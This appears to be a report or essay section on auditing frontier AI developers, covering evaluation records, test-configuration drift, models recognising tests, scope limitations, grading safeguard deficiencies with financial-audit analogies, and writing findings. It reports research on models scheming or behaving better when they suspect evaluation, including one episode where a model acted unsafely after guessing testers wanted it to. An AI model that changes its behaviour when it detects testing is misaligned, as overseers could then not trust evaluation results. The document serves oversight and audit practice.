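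A result such as "the model completed 2 of 40 hacking tasks" means little without this record. If the testers made one attempt per task and gave the model no tools, it may be capable of much more. The low score is more reassuring if specialists spent six weeks improving the model's prompts and tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. That is a poor way to test a model that customers use as an agent to work through long tasks with access to software.

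OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. This list is a good minimum for an audit report. The auditor should add the number of attempts and the time spent, since a developer's determined opponents may have much more time and make many more attempts.

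#### Whether the version tested is the one in use

Testers often have good reasons to use a version of the model that ordinary customers can't reach. In a post about outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) explained that some use custom configurations with lowered safeguards, to measure underlying capability rather than ordinary behaviour in public products. Such a test helps show what a thief could do with stolen weights, but a working attack written with the filters off is not evidence of a fault in the filters. A refusal in the public product doesn't show that the model is harmless, because that test measures what the safeguards currently let through.

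An audit report should identify more than the model's name, because a developer can alter the risk without changing the weights, by changing the filters, the standing instructions, the tools, or the rules that send some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and expect auditors from AAL-2 upwards to verify that the systems they examine are the ones in use. The auditor should record the settings tested, explain how they were matched to the live product, and say which later changes, such as adding web access, would make the conclusion lapse.

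#### Whether the model recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines this difference as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions that resemble ordinary use. In the paper's worked example, testers observe scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with instructions) in 5% of runs, against a safety limit of 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use would be 25%, which is above the limit.

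They also prove that an average score across test-like and ordinary settings can't reveal a gap between the two. A model that behaves well in every test-like setting and badly in every ordinary one scores 50% on an equal mix, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both. The auditor therefore needs to report results for the two settings separately.

A model's ability to recognise a test weakens some conclusions more than others. If the model produced a working attack during a test, it can produce one, whether or not it recognised the test. The conclusion "The model rarely deceives users" is much more vulnerable, because the auditor is inferring how often the model deceives users in ordinary use from behaviour that the test may have changed.

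The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, found signs in models' visible reasoning that the models suspected an evaluation in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model kept acting on feedback. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed suspicion and 39% of the others. That gap could partly reflect which tasks aroused suspicion, and the paper concluded that awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it poured a liquid anyway because it decided that the testers probably wanted it to.

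An auditor who reads a model's reasoning will also miss cases where the model recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic found explicit remarks about being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from an alignment evaluation. Because these were different tests, the figures don't show exactly how much the transcripts miss, but an auditor who read only transcripts should disclose that.

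Even a well-measured recognition rate can combine different kinds of suspicion, since a model may suspect a test of its formatting or a test of its willingness to cause harm. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that the combined percentage can change while the safety-related part does not. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, gives a similar warning about safety claims that don't specify which kind of awareness the testers measured. An auditor should report how the team looked for recognition, what kind it found, and the failure rates in runs with and without it.

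### Wording a scope limitation

A scope limitation is anything the auditor could not see or test that limits the report's conclusions. A useful description of one identifies the missing evidence and the conclusion the auditor can't reach without it. The following examples are invented.

| General disclaimer | Specific limitation |
|---|---|
| "Our access was subject to certain limitations." | "The developer did not show us the access logs for the servers that store the model weights, so we conclude nothing about who has copied the weights." |
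| "We relied on information from management." | "We took the number of internal models, 14, from a company list and did not check it against computing records. Our conclusions cover only those 14." |
| "Test results may not reflect real-world behaviour." | "In 31 of 200 runs the model remarked that it was probably in a test, so we give no estimate of how often it deceives users in ordinary use." |

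All three disclaimers are true, but they mislead because they apply equally to everything in the report. A reader who sees "we found no unauthorised copying of the weights" a few pages later will assume that the auditor checked the logs. The same disclaimers could appear in every report the firm writes, so regular readers learn to skip them. A serious refusal of access then looks like routine caution, which rewards a developer for withholding its worst records.

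The conclusions also have to reflect the limitation. An auditor who concludes nothing about copying of the weights can't then call the company's security effective without making an exception for the weights. If the auditor saw logs for two months out of six, the report should still give the result for those two months and draw no conclusion about the other four.

In some cases the missing evidence undermines the whole assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The refusal gave readers less information than a score would have, but a score might have given them false confidence.

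The auditor should also distinguish evidence that nobody requested, evidence that the developer refused to provide, and evidence that the auditor saw but left out of the public version. Only the refusal suggests the developer may have something to hide. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a similar rule for scoring developers' public documents. Unreported work earns little or no credit, while redacted work can earn partial credit if the document explains what is missing, why, and what readers can still assess.

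When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference. This would remove the incentive to withhold bad records, but an auditor who reports a safeguard as broken solely because the company withheld the logs has no direct evidence for that finding. It seems better to treat the safeguard as unverified, give it no credit when judging the company's overall protection, and report the refusal separately.

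Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused an IVO the access required by the bill could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. To be useful in such a case, the report's description of the limitation should give the date of the request, the records requested, why the assessment needed them, and the developer's answer. If the report mentioned only "certain limitations", the Attorney General would have to reconstruct these details from the IVO's files.

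## Grading a problem as a deficiency, a material weakness or a failure

An audit of a frontier developer could find dozens of problems, from a review filed late to an unsecured way to access the model. Directors and regulators need to know which of them could lead to catastrophe, so the auditor has to grade each one. The FRONTIER Act uses "failure", "deficiency" and "material weakness" without defining them, so auditors have to take definitions from elsewhere. US financial auditing has definitions of "deficiency" and "material weakness", along with tests that auditors have applied for nearly two decades.

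### The financial auditor's scale

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), when they examine controls over financial reporting (the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts). The standard has three grades for problems in these controls.

A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. In a design deficiency, the control is missing or would not work even if everyone followed it. In an operating deficiency, the design is sound, but the control does not run as intended or the person running it lacks the authority or skill. For example, requiring two managers to approve every large payment is a sound control, but it is not running as intended if a payment goes through with only one approval.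 The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer lists this lapse as an example of a possible deficiency.

A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that creates a "reasonable possibility" that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting.

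If a company has even one material weakness, the most serious grade, the auditor must publicly give an adverse opinion on the company's controls, unless restrictions on the audit prevent an opinion altogether. The auditor reports a significant deficiency, the next grade down, to the board's audit committee in writing, and investors may never hear of it. Companies therefore have a strong reason to argue for the lower grade.

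The auditor grades a problem by how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large the misstatement could be. A "reasonable possibility" is any likelihood greater than remote, and the auditor does not have to quantify it. The possible size depends on the sums and the volume of transactions exposed to the deficiency.

The auditor must consider deficiencies together when they affect the same account, since several modest ones can add up to a material weakness. A compensating control, another safeguard that limits the damage, can lower the grade, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. A monthly review that catches only errors above $10 million does not compensate for a gap that could let through a $4 million error, if $4 million is material for that company.

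Under the standard, the auditor should also check their own judgement by considering whether the problem might stop prudent officials, managing their own affairs, from being reasonably confident in the records. If it might, the auditor should treat the problem as a sign of a material weakness. The equivalent question for AI is whether a prudent director who learned of the gap on the day it began would have left the product running.

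### ISO's major and minor nonconformities

Auditors who certify management systems, such as a company's arrangements for information security, use a different scale, set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, its standard for certification bodies, a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can amount to a major one if they show a systemic failure. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has dealt with any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for dealing with a minor one.

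An ISO auditor starts from the requirement, while a financial auditor starts from what could go wrong in the accounts. The ISO scale therefore fits a compliance audit better, and the financial scale fits an adequacy assessment better. But a weakness of the ISO scale is that it depends on the developer's own promises.

An AI auditor can give each finding two labels, one for whether the developer broke a commitment and one for how much the problem weakens protection against catastrophe. A paperwork lapse might break a clear commitment but create almost no danger, while a missing safeguard might create serious danger even though the developer never promised to have it.

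"Failure" is most useful as a name for an event rather than as the highest grade on either scale. A safeguard fails when it does not do its job, even if nobody is harmed. A trivial deficiency can cause a failure, such as when a filter stops working for four seconds during a restart. A material weakness can also exist before any known failure, for example if nobody has tested whether the filter works on requests in Korean. The report should therefore record each failure with its dates and grade the underlying condition separately.

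The auditor may be the only person who tells the regulator about some failures. The bill before the US House of Representatives would make developers report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. That term covers unauthorised access to or theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. It does not cover a safeguard that was off for two months without any known misuse.

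### Carrying the tests over to catastrophic risk

The financial test of likelihood is based on decades of experience. Companies sometimes have to restate their accounts, which means reissuing them to correct errors. The most serious type, a "Big R" restatement, occurred at a rate of about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Publication on Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025). Among 3,500 listed companies, that would be about 105 cases a year from which to learn which weaknesses lead to restatements.

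Frontier AI has no comparable record. Suppose five developers have each run frontier models for three years without a catastrophe. By the sampling formula for clean results, those 15 developer-years are consistent with any true annual rate up to 18% per developer, including one in a million. Waiting for better data is also a poor option. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, but some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would remove that chance to learn.

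The phrase "more than remote" is also a problem, because an accountant might well call a 1% annual chance remote, but few people would accept a 1% annual chance of an incident that kills thousands. It seems better to apply the test to the safeguards. The auditor would assume that a capable person tries to misuse the model, and ask whether there is a reasonable possibility that the safeguards would fail to stop or detect the attempt in time. The auditor can gather evidence on that question, whereas estimates of how many such people exist and how many will try this year are mostly guesswork.

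Under this version, every developer would have a material weakness all the time, because a sufficiently determined attacker will eventually get past any filter. The auditor can avoid this by grading a flaw on how much effort an attacker still needs. If a framework assumes that misuse would take a skilled team several weeks, a flaw that shortens this by a day is a deficiency, and one that lets an amateur succeed in an afternoon is a material weakness. Most cases will fall between these and need judgement. The measured effort will also go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates assurance about a model's own behaviour as the fastest to decay, because new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) keep appearing.

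Magnitude is also hard to judge. A company can't usually overstate an account by more than the amount recorded in it, so a small account limits the damage from overstatement, a common error. Low traffic through an AI product doesn't limit the damage in the same way, because a few answers to one person might be enough to cause serious harm. The US legal texts set a minimum size for a catastrophe, but none states the probability at which a risk of that size becomes unacceptable.

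Developers could fill the gap in their frameworks, but they mostly haven't. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition. The scores cover published commitments, so an auditor should ask for any firmer limits the company may have in private. If there are none, the auditor has to write down a working threshold before grading anything and include it in the report.

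Attackers also make the scale harder to apply. The PCAOB tells financial auditors that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error, but the typical accounting fraudster works inside the company and has a job to lose. People who misuse a model can be anywhere, open new accounts and try every product the company offers. An average across products describes how well the safeguards handle people who don't know where the gaps are, but protection against people who look for the gaps is only as good as the weakest route.

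Aggregation carries over well if the auditor groups deficiencies by the path to harm instead of by account or department. Suppose a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and a separate monitoring team, tested on its own, misses 20% of them. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of dangerous requests get past both, but as many as 5% could if both miss the same disguised wording. An auditor who grades the filter and the monitoring in separate chapters would not notice this difference.

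An AI auditor should grade a developer's controls over the whole audit period and state separately whether each problem still exists. Financial auditors grade controls as of a single date, normally the end of the company's year. If the company replaces a broken control in September and the auditor can see that the new one works, the old one need not affect the December opinion. That is reasonable for accounts, because the company can still correct them before publication. The same convention would do harm in AI audits, because a developer can't take back dangerous instructions that somebody downloaded in August.

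### An invented case

In this invented example, Developer A promises in its frontier AI framework that a classifier will screen requests on every route to its model and block those that seek help with biological weapons. The auditor finds that the batch interface, which customers use to submit large files of requests and collect the answers later, had no classifier for 61 days. This interface carried 4% of all requests.

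On the other routes, the classifier caught 95% of the dangerous test requests sent by the auditor's team. The auditor also drew 60 configuration changes at random and found that three lacked the safety sign-off the company requires. The logs show no misuse of the batch interface.

Developer A could accurately describe its protection as follows. If dangerous requests are spread across the routes in the same way as ordinary ones, the average share caught during the 61 days is

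0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.912, or 91.2%.

That is less than four percentage points below the result for the protected routes, so a summary that gave only the average would make the gap look minor, even though coverage on the open route was zero. Even on the company's assumption, the classifier missed 8.8% of dangerous requests. The batch interface carried 4% of the traffic but would have produced 45% of the misses (4 of the 8.8 percentage points).

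The lack of screening on the batch interface matters more if an attacker tries several routes. On a protected route, each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 14 to reach an even chance of success and 45 to reach a 90% chance. Each blocked attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the account and close it. On the batch interface, the first attempt would reach the model unscreened.

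Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed any of this. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, including whether its classifiers reliably block harmful outputs, from audits of the systems around the model, which show whether controls work in production. The 95% figure comes from the first kind of audit. The auditor found the open route only by checking which requests reached the classifier.

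### Two grades for the same gap

The grade depends on who could use the batch interface. In the first version of the case, anyone with a paid account could use it. In the second, only customers Developer A had vetted could, so the vetting may be a compensating control. Both versions assume the model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, which is the usual reason for such a promise. If thorough tests showed that it couldn't, the open route would still violate the framework but would hardly be a material weakness.

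| | Anyone with a paid account | Vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a safeguard | yes, for 61 days | yes, for 61 days |
| Breach of the framework | yes | yes |
| What an attacker had to do | open an account and send the request | pass the vetting or take over a vetted account |
| Grade of the open route | material weakness | significant deficiency if the vetting worked throughout; otherwise material weakness |
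| Grade of the missing sign-offs | part of the same material weakness | a separate deficiency, probably significant |

The grade is fairly clear when access is open. A person seeking help with a weapon needed only to have a payment card and know about a documented product. A prudent director who heard about this on the first day would have closed the interface or put the classifier in front of it.

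Vetting lowers the grade only if it passes the precision test. A credit check would not stop a biological attack, and neither would a thorough check of a university if 3,000 people there could then use its account anonymously. The auditor would want evidence that the vetting covered identity and purpose, that it included the people who sent requests, and that nobody got access without it during the 61 days. If the list of vetted customers is short, the auditor should check every record instead of a sample.

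Effective vetting does not remove the finding, because Developer A promised in its framework to put a classifier on every route and made no exception for trusted customers. As a compensating control, vetting affects only how dangerous the gap was. If Developer A thinks that vetting is an adequate substitute, it can amend its framework and publish its reasons.

The sign-offs are harder to grade. Three of the 60 sampled changes lacked one, which is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 1% to 14%. The PCAOB accepts that a control can have some deviations and still be effective. A 1% rate on routine changes might be tolerable, while 14% would suggest that staff treat the sign-off as optional. The sample is too small to distinguish between these rates, and the auditor should either enlarge it or report that limit.

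The grade also depends on which changes lacked a sign-off. Three missing approvals for changes to the layout of an internal dashboard would be a minor lapse, but a single missing approval for a change that sends requests around the classifier could open another way past it, even if few approvals are missing overall.

The auditor should consider the sign-offs and the open route together, because a safety sign-off is one of the controls meant to stop an unprotected product from going live. If the change that opened the batch interface had no sign-off, the control failed in operation. If somebody signed it off without checking for a classifier, the control had a design deficiency. In either case, Developer A may have other open routes that the auditor hasn't found. Vetting customers on the batch interface makes the sign-off problem only slightly less severe, because the next route to open might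 not be limited to vetted customers.

A different auditor could reasonably call the second version of the open route a material weakness too, arguing that one stolen account would have been enough. The scale can't settle that disagreement, but it narrows it to how easily someone could take over a vetted account, which the auditors could test.

### Why clean logs do not settle the grade

Under the PCAOB standard, a deficiency's severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a misstatement, not on whether one has occurred. Developer A's managers will probably point out that nothing happened, but that does not make the deficiency less severe. Auditors also have to test the control itself, and may not infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts.

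The same rule makes sense for catastrophic risk, where serious attempts are rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody makes one serious attempt through the batch interface in any 61-day period. The chance of a period without successful misuse is then 90% with no classifier and 99.5% with a classifier that catches 95% of attempts. Clean periods are therefore normal in both cases. An auditor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the route had a classifier, and then learned only that the period was clean, should raise that probability to about 52.5%.

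The logs may also be poor evidence of whether misuse occurred. Companies often find misuse by reviewing what their classifiers flag, and this interface had no classifier. "The logs show no misuse" could mean that someone read the requests and found none, or only that nothing was flagged. If Developer A kept the requests, the auditor could run the classifier over them now. This would be much better evidence, but the classifier would still miss about 5% of dangerous requests, and perhaps more if someone had split a project into harmless-looking questions.

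Harm can also come long after the request, because a person who got help during the 61 days might need a year or more to use it.

Evidence of harm would be far more informative than its absence. Finding that someone had used the interface to work on a pathogen would confirm the weakness and make the matter urgent. The financial standard uses some findings in the same one-sided way. Its indicators of a material weakness include fraud by senior management, a restatement to correct a material error, a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee.

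These indicators have fairly natural equivalents in AI. Senior staff might have hidden a test result, or the company might have withdrawn a published safety claim. An outsider might have found an open route that the company's own monitoring would not have caught. Weak oversight could be the most common indicator. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. A gap in a published document gives the auditor a reason to examine the board's oversight, though it does not prove that the board is inattentive.

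### Whether auditors report weaknesses before trouble

A good scale is of little use if auditors apply it only after the damage is public. Most of the evidence on this comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX 404), which requires managers of US listed companies, and in many cases their auditors, to report on the company's financial controls.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, and checked whether the original reports had mentioned the weaknesses. Only 32.4% of the companies had disclosed them, according to a summary of the work (Rice and Weber 2011). The others and their auditors had reported that the controls were effective. The share disclosing weaknesses also fell over time.

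Incentives seem to explain part of this. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, paid their auditor more for non-audit work or used one of the largest audit firms. They were more likely to report one if they were in financial distress, if the auditor put in more effort, or if the auditor or management had recently changed. These correlations can't show that the fees led auditors to leave weaknesses unreported, since large companies also have more complicated controls to examine.

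The 32.4% comes from a sample of restatements, so it is not an estimate of the share of all weaknesses that companies report. A company that reports a weakness early may fix it before it causes an error, and so never appear in the sample. According to the study, it is unclear whether the results extend to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined what happened to companies that had warned of material weaknesses before restating their accounts. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes the sample as 659 companies that restated between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged them only when they restated. So 30% of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness did so before restating. This is close to the earlier figure, though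 the samples may overlap.

The companies that gave a warning fared no better afterwards, and often worse. They were 5 to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, 15 to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief, and about 6% more likely to face enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. Their explanation is that managers who have reported a weakness can't later claim that they didn't know about it.

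Auditors can also lose fees by reporting a material weakness. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe studied 885 offices of 358 US audit firms from 2004 to 2016. CFO Dive reports that fee growth the next year was about 8% lower at offices that had reported a client's material weakness, on top of fees lost when the criticised clients left. Rowe attributed the slower growth to reputation, since other companies hear about the auditor's opinion.

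Auditors also miss things, so reluctance is only part of the explanation. *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, by Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, used confidential records from PCAOB inspections of audit firms. It found that weaknesses went unreported in significant part because auditors failed to detect the relevant controls, and that poor incentives and lack of expertise contributed.

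*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) gives inspection figures that also suggest finding weaknesses is harder than grading them. Inspectors criticised auditors for inadequate testing of controls in 17% of the audits they examined, and for poorly assessing the severity of a known weakness in 2%. The comparison somewhat understates how hard grading is, since auditors can misjudge the severity of a weakness only after finding it.

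DeFond and Lennox also found that auditors improve after inspectors criticize their work. For audit firms whose inspection reports contained few criticisms of their control audits (the 10th percentile), the predicted probability of then issuing an adverse opinion on a client's controls was 2.0%. For firms whose reports contained many (the 90th percentile), it was 5.2%. Clients with misstated accounts became more likely to receive adverse opinions, so the firms weren't simply becoming more cautious.

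The American Accounting Association (2017) described a study of about 14,000 auditor opinions on internal controls. When auditors reported a material weakness, fraud was more likely to come to light within the next three years.

Japanese evidence on incentives is similar to the American evidence. Yazawa (2015), in *The Incentive Factors for the (Non-)Disclosure of Material Weakness in Internal Control*, compared companies that disclosed weaknesses in 2009 to 2012 with similar companies that probably had weaknesses but did not disclose them. The companies that did not disclose had longer-serving managers, lower audit fees and fewer outside directors, and were more likely to use one of the three largest audit firms.

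Reporting a material weakness may make an auditor more lenient afterwards. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) describes an experiment in which auditors who had reported a material weakness went on to accept more aggressive accounting from the client than auditors who had reported none. The researchers attribute this to psychological licensing, in which people who have done something strict or virtuous feel freer to be lenient later. An AI auditor who has just given the batch interface the worst grade might then grade the security of the weights too leniently. Having a different person grade each area would be an easy precaution.

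### What the financial evidence suggests for AI

The studies give regulators good reason to be wary of clean reports, especially in the first years. In the 2023/2024 filing year, 279 of 3,502 US annual reports, or 8%, disclosed material weaknesses, according to a KPMG count in *Internal Controls* (2025). If the same rate applied to five frontier developers, there would be a 66% chance that none disclosed one in a given year. But the controls at AI companies are newer and probably weaker than those over accounts, so if a first round of audits reported no material weaknesses, the auditors would probably have failed to report some.

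They also suggest where an auditor should spend time. If the main problem is that relevant controls are missing, the auditor should use network and billing records, as well as the company's own diagrams, to list every route to the model before testing any safeguard. An auditor who tested Developer A's classifier without first listing the routes would have measured 95% and graded the classifier fairly, but missed the company's worst problem.

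AI auditors could face stronger penalties for candour than financial auditors do. Developers will resist the more severe grades because an Illinois audit can supply evidence for a lawsuit. An AI auditor will also have few other clients, perhaps three in total, whereas a large accounting firm can lose one client in a city and keep dozens. For IVOs, however, the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would encourage over-reporting, and the financial studies offer little evidence about that.

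Of the remedies in the financial evidence, regular inspection of the auditors looks the most promising. It would be harder for a new AI regulator to copy, because the PCAOB inspects hundreds of firms and can compare their work, while the AI regulator might have only a few audits to examine.

The comparison fails most seriously on how anyone would learn that an auditor had been wrong. Errors in accounts tend to surface within a few years, and a restatement then lets researchers check the auditor's report. Researchers can also check whether companies that restate their accounts were more likely to have changed auditors beforehand. The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* found that 29% of companies with serious restatements had switched auditors in the year before, against 11% of companies generally. Some may have wanted a more lenient auditor, and in other cases the new auditor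 may have found the old one's mistakes.

An unreported weakness at an AI developer might never surface, or only in the catastrophe that the audit was meant to prevent. A regulator could partly check an auditor's grades by giving the same evidence to a second auditor, without the first one's grades, and comparing the results. To check whether an auditor misses problems, the regulator could ask a developer to switch off a safeguard on an isolated copy of its system and see whether the auditor notices.

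## Writing up a finding

After grading a problem, the auditor has to write it up so that a director can act on it and a regulator can check it. None of the Illinois, California or federal texts prescribes a form for the write-up. US government auditing is a good model. Its findings cover the requirement, what the auditor found, why it happened and what harm it caused or could cause.

### Criterion, condition, cause and effect

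The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes the Yellow Book, the standards that government auditors follow. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. It changed the rules on how audit organisations manage quality, but GAO lists no change to the structure of a finding.

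GAO's *Requirements* lists four parts of a finding. The criterion is the law, contract, standard or expected performance the auditor judges the organisation against. The condition is the situation the auditor found. The cause is the reason the condition differs from the criterion, and the effect is the actual or potential consequence of that difference.

For example, a safety rule requires a fire door to stay shut (criterion), but an inspector finds it wedged open (condition). Staff opened it because the ventilation is broken (cause), and a fire could now spread to the next room (effect). If the inspector left out the cause, the manager would probably tell staff to shut the door, and they would open it again because the ventilation would still be broken.

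The condition can also be that a developer partly meets the criteria. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, from a course for government auditors, defines the condition as the extent to which an organisation meets the criteria. If a developer promised to vet every customer and vetted 90%, the finding should state the 90% figure.

GAO lets auditors omit parts of a finding that the purpose of the audit doesn't require. An auditor who only has to report how far a programme has progressed can report the condition alone. An Illinois auditor has less freedom, because the act calls for an explanation of any deviation, which is hard to give without stating a cause.

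The structure also helps when one event involves both a broken rule and a weak control. In GAO's example, an auditor finds that an organisation broke a law and then learns that it had designed one of its controls badly. The breach is the finding and the control deficiency is its cause. If the auditor reported them in separate chapters, the board might correct the breach without fixing the control.

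### What an AI finding also needs

A finding about an AI developer should include the model and version, the route or internal use affected, and the first and last dates of the problem. If the auditor can show only that the problem existed on two days of testing, they should give those two dates and state that the start date is unknown.

Each key fact needs a reference, such as the number of a log extract, so that someone else can trace it. GAO's *Report Content* describes a check called referencing, in which an experienced auditor from outside the team compares the facts, figures and dates with the evidence. AI auditors would benefit from the same check, since one wrong date could give a developer's lawyers a reason to question the whole report.

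GAO generally considers original documents more reliable than copies, and the auditor's own observation more reliable than indirect evidence. It considers evidence less reliable when the organisation's controls are weak. This is a problem for an auditor investigating a broken safeguard, who may have to rely on logs kept by the team that broke it. To establish when the gap at Developer A occurred, the auditor could compare the safety team's logs with billing records, which another department keeps for another purpose.

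The finding should give the grade and the reasons for it, and state the auditor's confidence separately. Samadi separates the two in a similar way when scoring developers' public documents, because a well-organised document can rest on evidence that no outsider has seen. In an audit finding, it is better to give a confidence level for each part, since an auditor may be certain that a safeguard was missing but unsure why. GAO requires auditors to describe significant limits in the evidence both beside the finding they affect and in the section on scope.

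Auditors must relate the number of problems to the number of cases they examined. "Three changes lacked a sign-off" could mean three out of three or three out of 5,000. GAO also advises against adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism the evidence doesn't support. For example, "The classifier was off for 61 days" doesn't need "alarmingly", because readers can see from the number of days that the problem is serious.

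### Choosing the criterion

When the criterion is a statute, the finding can directly support enforcement. But GAO notes that a court may have to make the final decision on whether an organisation broke the law. Government auditors therefore report violations that have occurred or are "likely to have occurred", and an AI auditor can use the same wording.

The criterion for a compliance audit is usually a commitment in the developer's framework. The auditor should quote the commitment exactly and give the framework's version and date, which are easy to get wrong. Samadi corrected a background dossier that gave the wrong date for OpenAI's framework and relied on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's when version 3.1 was current.

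The criterion can also be a claim in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Some safety cases argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and others that safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. Suppose a developer's safety case assumes that staff review every flagged request within an hour, but the records show a typical delay of nine hours. The auditor has a finding even if the framework sets no one-hour limit, because part of the developer's argument for releasing the model no longer holds.

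Some safety claims are too vague to audit. Under Samadi's test, a safety claim is auditable if a reader can identify its subject, its scope, the threat it addresses, the threshold, the evidence and the decision that depends on it. The claim "our safeguards are robust" would fail on nearly all of these.

An auditor can use an outside standard, such as one for information security, to support a finding that the developer's protection is inadequate. The standard can support a finding that the developer broke a promise only if the framework adopts it. The auditor should explain why the standard suits this developer, whose first objection will be that it never agreed to follow it.

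### When a framework is too vague to breach

Many framework commitments are hard to use as audit criteria. Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI provide detailed evidence of this in their review of 12 companies' frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, weighted by importance, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

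Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The last column below gives the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best commitment on each criterion from any of the 12.

| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best of all 12 combined |
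|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 51% |

A framework loses points for leaving a subject out as well as for vague wording, so a median of 18% does not mean that auditors could test only 18% of the commitments. Older industries have also had decades longer to meet such criteria. The ranking needs some caution because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and the study scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

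The quoted wording is more useful to an auditor than the scores. Google DeepMind said in its framework that its mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary", which the company could hardly breach. Meta described periodic exercises to identify new threats but didn't specify how often it would run them. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months, so an auditor would need little more than the dates of the evaluations to check compliance.

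Even a commitment that scored well can be hard to apply. Anthropic received 75% for external review partly because it promised outside compliance reviews "approximately" every year. A 12-month gap would clearly comply and a 24-month gap clearly wouldn't, but auditors could disagree about 16 months. This uncertainty can affect penalties, because California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

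The auditor can resolve some of this before fieldwork by asking the developer to state in writing how it interprets each vague commitment. If the developer says that "regular" testing means monthly, the auditor can check for monthly tests and include that interpretation in the report. If the developer won't say, the auditor could use an internal manual that calls for monthly tests, because GAO accepts defined business practices and expected performance as criteria.

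Where the framework leaves a decision to the developer's judgement, the auditor can check whether anyone made it. If a developer promises outside testing "where appropriate", there should be a record of who considered it, when and on what evidence. If there is no record, the auditor can report that the developer has no evidence that it made the decision its framework calls for.

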